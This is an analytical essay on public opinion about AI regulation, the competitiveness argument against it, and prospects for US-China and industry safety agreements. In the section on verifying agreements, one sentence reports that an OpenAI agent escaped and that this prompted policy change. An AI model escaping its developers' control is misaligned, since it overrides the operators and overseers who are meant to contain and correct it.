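Kuo and Gallego asked about specific restrictions, while Battiston and colleagues asked whether politicians should intervene at all, and a person who wants subsidies for AI could also say yes to that. The optimistic statement raised support for innovation tax credits by 3.3 points, but all three statements also slightly raised support for regulation. Changes in general demand for intervention are therefore a poor guide to support for specific rules.

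The arguments against regulation were also quite different. Kuo and Gallego attached a downside to each policy, so people had to weigh it. The optimistic politician praised the technology without mentioning any downside to regulation. Trump and David Sacks warn that rules will make America lose, so Kuo and Gallego's wording is closer to what they say about AI.

The later study had a stronger message about workers. Its pessimistic politician described a decline in jobs across the economy, which anyone might fear, while Kuo and Gallego's protection argument described a threat to particular groups, such as older and less educated workers. Timing may also have mattered, since the earlier survey took place only a few months after ChatGPT's release. The choice of countries probably didn't matter, because both studies included Germany and Italy and each found similar results across its countries.

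In both experiments, the most effective message warned of a loss to the whole economy, from regulation in one and from technology in the other. If that is why these messages worked, the competitiveness argument has an advantage over promises of progress, because it is usually a warning. Neither study ran the fairer test of comparing "we will lose jobs to China if we regulate AI" with "we will lose jobs to AI."

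#### From opinions to action

Battiston and colleagues also invited people to support a petition on the website Change.org. In the control group, 45 percent were willing to, and reading the optimistic or balanced statement lowered that share by about 3 points. But only about 3 percent of the whole sample signed. Of those who signed, 52 percent chose a balanced petition, 36 percent a pessimistic one and 12 percent an optimistic one.

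The researchers conclude that politicians have little to gain from making AI a bigger issue. This fits Borwein and colleagues' finding that appeals about automation did not change support for candidates. But the experiment took place before AI companies and their opponents spent heavily on the 2026 midterms, so it may underestimate how many people would act now.

### Naming China

Kuo and Gallego's respondents read about "other countries," while American politicians name one. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested that version in 2018, when few Americans had an opinion on AI. Their chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes how all respondents first read that analysts saw an AI arms race beginning between the United States and China. Some then read one of three short news articles:

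- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a National Security Council official.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

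The article about staying ahead had little effect on agreement with either statement. Musk's warning lowered agreement with military investment by 27 percent, but Hawking's similar warning had no clear effect. The Musk result could be due to chance. The experiment made six comparisons with the control group (three articles, each tested on two statements), and if no article had any effect, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5 percent level would be about one in four.

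It is also too early to conclude that rivalry with China doesn't sway voters, because the control group had already read about the arms race, so the article about staying ahead had little to add. The experiment does show that people didn't see racing and cooperating as opposites. Their answers to the two statements were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), and on average they weakly agreed with both.

A small pilot study suggests that rivalry may instead turn people against the rival's products. In *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, Zhang and Zu described a technology to 199 Americans, varying how advanced it was and who owned it, and asked whether the government should restrict or encourage its use. Higher scores meant more support for encouraging it. A domestic technology scored 3.5 whether it was advanced or average. An average technology from a competing country scored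 2.9, and an advanced one scored 2.6. The sample is too small for the exact scores to mean much, but the pattern matches the Teamsters' position on Chinese trucks.

### Safety against innovation

The experiments described so far tested messages. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested policies, with a conjoint experiment on 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 respondents compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Three features varied at random:

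| Feature | Options |
|---|---|
| Objective | Innovation or safety |
| Who regulates | Government or technology firms |
| Level | National or international |

A proposal's objective mattered most. People chose safety-first proposals about 56 percent of the time and innovation-first ones about 44 percent, a difference of 12 percentage points. The other two features had about a quarter as much effect.

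The preference is stronger than 56 percent suggests, because two proposals in a pair could have the same objective. If the survey set each feature independently, half of the pairs would share an objective, and safety would win 50 percent of the time in those. The share p that chose safety when the objectives differed then follows from

0.56 = (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × p)

which gives p = 0.62. That is a clear majority, but almost four in ten choices still went to innovation.

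Americans, along with the British and the Germans, were among the keenest on safety. If the public in a leading country wanted above all to protect its lead, Americans should have been among the keenest on innovation instead. The preference for safety was weaker in Brazil and South Africa, weaker still in India, and too small in China to distinguish reliably from chance. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India care more about growth from technology, which would be a domestic reason to want AI, much like the Chinese government's reasons for AI Plus.

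Rivalry may have influenced views on who should regulate AI. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference, while respondents in the other five countries preferred international regulation.

The experiment didn't mention falling behind, though, so it didn't test whether the competitiveness argument changes people's minds. A respondent may prefer safety to innovation and still switch sides when told that China will win. Polls that describe the trade-off between safety and falling behind are the next best evidence.

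### How the question changes the answer

Americans say they want their country to lead in AI, but the share who say so depends on the response scale. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of 2,000 people surveyed that spring rated American leadership at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. RAND took this as strong public agreement with the White House. A year later, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reported that only 43 percent of 3,488 adults called American leadership extremely or very important, while another 34 percent called it somewhat important.

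The two surveys may be consistent. About 44 percent of RAND's respondents chose 9 or 10, which is close to Pew's figure. Most of the difference in the headlines comes from counting a 6 out of 10 as agreement that the race is crucial.

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes polling by Change Research that asked what people would give up for stricter AI rules, which RAND and Pew did not ask. In March 2025, most registered voters preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive. In April 2026, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. The 2025 survey also found majorities for keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress, so voters want both the lead and stricter rules, but mostly choose the rules when they must pick.

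*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a September 2026 Politico poll in which 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down, and perhaps fall behind, to reduce that risk.

| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | Importance of American leadership, 0 to 10 | 72 percent chose 6 or more |
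| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Importance of American leadership, in words | 43 percent chose "extremely" or "very" |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Stricter rules, even if companies become less competitive | Majority in favor |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China may take the lead | Majority in favor |
| Politico, September 2026 | Slowing down and perhaps falling behind, to reduce the risk from AI | Split |

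The word "rules" probably explains some of the gap between the last two. A voter can support stricter rules while doubting that they would make America lose its lead. That doubt is harder to hold about slowing down, because the delay is the policy. Opponents of regulation therefore do better when they can describe a safety rule as a slowdown, as Speaker Johnson did when he answered Amodei's essay by attacking a moratorium.

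Republicans may have reacted more than other voters to the mention of China. In the 2025 Change Research survey, majorities in every party group chose stricter rules over keeping companies competitive. In 2026, when the question mentioned China, Swartz writes only that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. The wording may have reduced Republican support, but so may a year of Trump's speeches about the AI race.

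Pew's figures also raise a doubt about how the argument is supposed to work. If fear of falling behind makes people want to race, those who think China is ahead should care most about American leadership. The comparison between groups runs the other way:

| Group | Think China is ahead | Call American leadership extremely or very important |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 43 percent | 34 percent |
| Republicans | 30 percent | 54 percent |
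| Women | 41 percent | 36 percent |
| Men | 31 percent | 50 percent |

The party rows include people who lean toward a party. Individuals within each group may still behave as the argument predicts, but party and gender matter more than beliefs about who is winning. RAND similarly found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China taking the lead. RAND concludes that this worry comes from general attitudes to China, which would help explain why politicians can make the same argument about one technology after another.

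### The gap between opinion and policy

By the fall of 2026, most Americans wanted more regulation of AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the share at 66 percent overall and 61 percent among Republicans, while 12 percent of Americans wanted less. Navigator is a progressive project, but other pollsters found much the same. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults in which 64 percent overall and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize protecting American workers and keeping AI under human control, but the federal government had done little about either.

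Europe has a similar gap between public opinion and policy. In 2025 YouGov found that 55 to 73 percent of people in each of seven EU countries thought effective regulation was more important than encouraging AI development. That November the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act.

The competitiveness argument may reduce support for regulation even if a majority still favors it. Kuo and Gallego's experiment suggests that it does, at least for rules on workplace technology. But to shape American policy mainly by persuading the public, the argument would have to bring opinion at least close to an even split. Support for more regulation instead rose by six points between December 2025 and October 2026, according to Navigator Research, while the president was telling Americans that they were in a race.

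The argument could still work through a smaller group of voters. Trump's voters put more weight on the US lead in AI than other Americans do, and Labow reports that Republicans and Democrats disagree about how much the government should prioritize competition with other countries. A Republican politician who cites China to oppose a testing rule changes the subject from whether to regulate, where most Republicans disagree with him, to competition with China, where most agree. That could protect him from his own voters without changing anyone's mind about the rule.

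Politicians may not need much protection, because few people base their vote on AI. Navigator's respondents still ranked it below inflation and the economy. Thirty-nine percent of adults in the AP-NORC survey trusted neither party to handle AI well, so a voter who wants stricter rules may not know whom to reward. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71 percent preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails, but telling a pollster this doesn't mean the issue will decide their vote.

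Labor politics has the same problem. Eight in ten Americans, far more than belong to unions, want workers protected from AI, but dockworkers won their job guarantees by closing ports. Unorganized majorities have had little effect on either kind of policy.

These findings make it more likely that the competitiveness argument works on officials and the people around them than on the public. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favored safety over innovation less strongly than others. Most officials and executives belong to that group. This is only indirect evidence, because the respondents were not officials. State legislators are officials, but they showed no special interest in the emailed story about China.

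When Trump canceled an AI order in May 2026, he sided with a few technology investors and executives over most Republican voters, who wanted the government to test AI models. Those voters may have influenced his later decision to sign an order, but testing remained voluntary.

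## What this means for agreeing on safety measures

If governments avoid safety rules because they fear a rival, they need an agreement with that rival. If the obstacle is a lobby, a president's dislike of regulation or voters who care more about prices, a treaty won't remove it, and supporters of the rules should focus on domestic politics.

### Two countries and one rule

Suppose two countries each decide whether to regulate frontier AI. The table shows how much one government values each outcome, on an arbitrary scale. The other government's table is the same.

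| | Rival regulates | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate | 3 | 0 |
| Don't regulate | 4 | 1 |

Each government does better by not regulating AI, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival regulates, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival doesn't. Both therefore choose not to regulate and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both regulated. A country that regulates first gets 0. An agreement helps by ruling out the outcomes in which only one country regulates, so each government chooses between 3 and 1.

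Each government would still like to get 4 by cheating, so the agreement has to be verifiable. Suppose the rival detects cheating with probability d and then drops its own rules, so that both countries get 1. On average, cheating is worth

4(1 − d) + 1d = 4 − 3d

This is less than 3, the value of complying, when d is above one third. The threshold rises with the value of racing ahead alone. If a government puts that value at 10, perhaps because it expects the first country with AGI to gain a permanent advantage, cheating is worth 10 − 9d, and complying is better only if the rival has a more than 7 in 9 chance of detecting the cheating. The more a government believes that the race has a single winner, the harder it is to design an agreement that both sides will keep.

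### When regulating pays at home

Now suppose that regulating is worth an extra 2 at home, because it prevents accidents or pleases voters.

| | Rival regulates | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate | 5 | 2 |
| Don't regulate | 4 | 1 |

Each government does better by regulating now, whatever its rival does, so both regulate without a treaty. The same is true for any gain at home above 1. California passed SB 53, the EU passed the AI Act and China issued its chatbot rules without a promise from a rival, so they presumably thought the rules worth having even if no rival followed.

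Protecting the ozone layer is a well-documented example. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites an American government estimate from the 1980s that cutting ozone-destroying chemicals would cost the United States $21 billion. The estimated benefits were about $1.4 trillion if it acted alone and $3.6 trillion under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limited the chemicals. The United States had reason to act whatever other countries did, but it still stood to gain a great deal from a treaty that brought in countries with less reason to act.

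Which table applies to a country can depend on the AI rule. Requiring developers to publish their safety plans puts little burden on them, while pausing training for a year could give away a lead. A government's willingness to adopt low-burden rules without other countries is therefore weak evidence that it would pause alone.

### The reciprocity test

Politics at home can also make regulating less attractive. If a government's payoff from regulating falls by 3, for example because donors object, regulating together is worth 0 to it and doing nothing together is still worth 1, so it would turn down even a perfectly verified treaty.

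Proposing a rule that binds both countries equally would test leaders who blame a rival for their refusal to regulate AI. A government held back only by rivalry should accept the rule. If it refuses, it has another reason or doubts that anyone can verify compliance.

The other reason could be a more extreme form of rivalry. A government that cares only about the gap between its own result and its rival's gets 0 if both regulate and 0 if neither does, so it sees no gain from a rule that binds both equally. Failing the test therefore doesn't prove that domestic politics is the cause.

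Limits that apply "equally" to both sides can still favor one of them. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some measure and the follower's scores 90. A ceiling of 110 for both lets the follower catch up, so the leader may object. A limit of 5 points a year for both preserves the gap, so the follower may object. A fairer test is to require the same testing period before every release, which delays both sides' models by the same amount and still lets the follower catch up by working faster.

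The order that Trump canceled in May came close to such a test, because China already required a security assessment before a chatbot's public launch. That makes the fear that only one side would be delayed less convincing, although the Chinese assessment is mostly about political content.

### Refusals in Paris and New York

In February 2025 about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris. The United States and Britain refused. The declaration was not binding, so signing it could not have weakened either country's position in the AI race, and China had already signed. By the reciprocity test, both governments refused for reasons other than competition with China.

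The United States and Britain gave nearly opposite reasons for refusing to sign the declaration at the Paris summit. Vance used his speech there to attack heavy regulation and warn against working with authoritarian governments. The British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and didn't deal seriously enough with national security. Both countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI alongside China in 2023. The American position changed under a new president. Britain also had a new government by then, but the Labour Party had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, so its refusal is harder to explain. A wish to stay close to Washington could explain it, though the government denied this.

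Trump's speech to the United Nations on September 22, 2026 is a somewhat better test because the proposals had more substance. Secretary-General António Guterres had just asked the leading AI countries to share information about emerging risks and called for a multilateral framework to manage them. According to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), Trump said the United States "totally rejects" any attempt at a "globalist scheme" to control AI, and that he would not stifle growth. He didn't offer to accept oversight if China did. A leader worried only about China would have had good reason to make that offer, since China would have had to accept it or be blamed for refusing.

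China's behavior also leaves room for doubt. Leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had called for binding safety measures before the meeting, but *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that neither the United States nor China supported them. Trump therefore never had to refuse a binding rule that China had accepted.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

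In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that he doubted the talks would be happening if China were leading. He expected to write American practices and values into the guardrails and then "roll those out to the world." This suggests that Washington is willing to cooperate from a position of strength and on its own terms, which falls short of agreeing to equal limits for both countries.

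On September 20, days before Xi's state visit, Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to warn each other about AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion. By September 26 both governments had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence." The leaders also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, but *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports no major breakthroughs at the summit.

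Details were still scarce in November. Bessent said the dialogue would let both sides compare how they test advanced models before release, but *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

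On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again to cover foreign data centers that rent computing power to Chinese customers. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent saying that this had "nothing to do with competition." He added that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that a week later neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

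Bessent's remark about competition fits the second payoff table. A president wants to control his own forces whatever the other side does, so he gives up little by making the promise. Biden and Xi made a similar promise in 2024, when they agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A small, fast engagement, such as a drone fight, is a harder case because the side that waits for a human may lose. Bessent said that humans should be involved in any military decision the technology makes, but he ruled out autonomy only for "major" actions, so it is unclear what the promise means for such a fight.

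Both countries accepted these measures, but none requires them to give up anything valuable in the race, so this says little about whether they would accept a limit that does. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that at the White House in September, Xi said AI should always remain "under human control," while Trump had posted that he wanted to keep it "exactly where it is." Xi sounds more open to limits, but he hasn't publicly offered a specific one.

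China also has reasons to distrust an American proposal to slow down. Amodei's September essay combined such a proposal with calls for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on Chinese companies that train their models on the output of American ones. In the state-run Global Times, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes the telecom expert Ma Jihua, who thinks companies that are struggling to stay ahead "want everyone else to slow down." Amodei, for his part, told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China didn't slow down.

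#### Checking the other side

A limit on training would be easier to verify than a promise about military software, because large training runs need many chips that are in one place or closely connected. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training and that developers keep a record of each run. Inspectors could then check whether the snapshots matched the record, but they would also have to know who owned the chips.

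Export controls may make safety agreements harder to verify. They give Chinese developers a reason to switch to Chinese chips, which would be harder for American inspectors to count. Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tried to build its own supply. If he is right, Washington will be less able each year to use American hardware for verification.

Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that more than 80 percent of the foreign policy experts surveyed expect AI governance to be fragmented in 2035. The experts considered a deal between the United States and China the most likely route to a binding agreement, and more than 70 percent thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. That matches the American record in 2026, when policy changed after Mythos and after OpenAI's agent escaped.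 Public attention may last only a few weeks after an accident, so negotiators could draft an agreement now.

Other countries don't have to wait. CERRE recommends that the EU work with middle powers such as Britain, Canada and Japan on a common approach. These countries depend heavily on foreign developers, so they have less of a lead to protect, and they can set conditions for access to their markets. But they can't control what American and Chinese companies do in their laboratories before a release.

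### Limits that companies could share

Companies face the same dilemma as countries, because a developer that spends three extra months on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them over time. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

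They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. On December 4 Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's own figures and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit based on perplexity to push developers toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks. Two developers could then both respect the limit and still compete to build models that are better at hacking.

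OpenAI and Anthropic do well on the reciprocity test so far, at least in words, since both are willing to discuss limits that would bind them. Brockman does less well on it if the limits become law. He helped launch Leading the Future, which campaigns for light regulation, so he may want limits only if companies write them.

Companies that agree on their own limits risk breaking antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). American courts normally require proof of an actual agreement, and public statements like these are rarely enough. A signed deal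 of the kind OpenAI has since proposed would provide that proof.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by setting the limits itself, as one of the December bills would allow, because companies that obey a federal rule are not colluding. But the limits would not bind Chinese developers in China.

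### Winning approval at home

The political scientist Robert Putnam explained in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) why leaders who both want an agreement may fail to reach one. He described negotiations as two-level games, in which each leader bargains with the other government and, at the same time, with the legislators, interest groups and voters whose approval the deal needs. He called the deals that could win approval at home the "win-set." Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

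Suppose Congress would accept a joint testing period of up to 30 days, and Chinese leaders would sign only for 14 days or more. Any period from 14 to 30 days would then work. If American developers persuade Congress to accept no more than 10 days, no deal is possible, even if the president wants one. A small win-set, meaning a narrow range of deals that Congress would accept, can also be useful in bargaining, because a negotiator can truthfully say that Congress would reject anything more.

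A formal US treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can block it. Presidents can avoid the vote by making an executive agreement, but their successors can usually drop it just as easily. Putnam used the term "involuntary defection" for a government that breaks a deal because it can't win approval at home. Trump repealed Biden's AI rules within hours of taking office, so Beijing has reason to worry that an American commitment won't last.

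Putnam's main example was the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise to world levels. He argued that neither government would have acted without both the summit and a domestic faction that already wanted the policy. An AI agreement would probably need the same combination. American supporters of mandatory testing could use a Chinese promise to win over colleagues who fear a one-sided rule.

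Trade agreements show how unions can shrink or enlarge a win-set. American unions fought the North American Free Trade Agreement, and the House approved it by 234 votes to 200 in 1993. In 2019 the House approved its replacement by 385 to 41, after Democrats had negotiated stronger labor enforcement and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, had endorsed the deal. Republicans also had a president of their own party to support, so union support doesn't explain the whole difference. The new agreement lets the United States act against individual Mexican factories that deny workers the right to organize. Unions accepted a deal with a low-wage competitor partly because they could see how it would be enforced.

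An AI agreement with China would be harder to approve if it included trade. China's main complaint is about chip controls, so the obvious bargain is to loosen them in return for limits on frontier models. Many members of Congress would reject that, and unions that want to ban Chinese vehicles would probably oppose any wider opening to Chinese products. Keeping chips out of the talks made the September agreement easier to reach, but it left out what China most wants.

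Public opinion is a smaller obstacle. Most Americans want stricter rules, though in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment they had no clear preference between national and international ones. Xi doesn't need a legislature's consent, but his government is counting on AI for growth, which limits what he can offer.

### Job protection or safety rules?

Unions would widen the range of safety agreements that could win domestic approval only if they wanted safety rules, and most of their recent demands have been about jobs. The dockworkers won one job for each new crane, and Hyundai's union wanted job protection against robots. Protecting jobs also promotes safety when a person's job is the safeguard, as with a safety driver in a truck or a manager who must review a dismissal. Frontier models involve few jobs of that kind. The actors' union supported SB 1047, but it was an exception.

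Unions have a stronger record on safety when their own members are in danger, as when they campaigned for the American workplace safety law of 1970. Reformers and governments, more than unions, led an earlier effort to ban matches made with white phosphorus, which destroyed the jaws of the workers who made them. Manufacturers could object to a national ban because foreign competitors would go on using the chemical. The Bern Convention of 1906 addressed that objection by banning the matches in several countries at once. In 1919 the founders of the International Labour Organization used the competitiveness argument to justify common rules, writing in its constitution that a country's failure to adopt humane working conditions is "an obstacle in the way of other nations."

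Match workers knew that phosphorus was hurting them, and a customs officer could have a match tested for it. A catastrophe caused by a frontier model would threaten union members no more than anyone else, while a layoff threatens them directly and sooner. Governments can also meet unions' demands about jobs without making AI safer. The federal truck bill won the Teamsters' support with licensing rules for remote drivers and money for training, and a future AI bill could similarly offer retraining.

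Fear for jobs could still add support for a slowdown, since people who fear layoffs and people who fear accidents could back the same limit on the pace of AI. But they would disagree about when to lift it, because better safeguards would satisfy only those who fear accidents.
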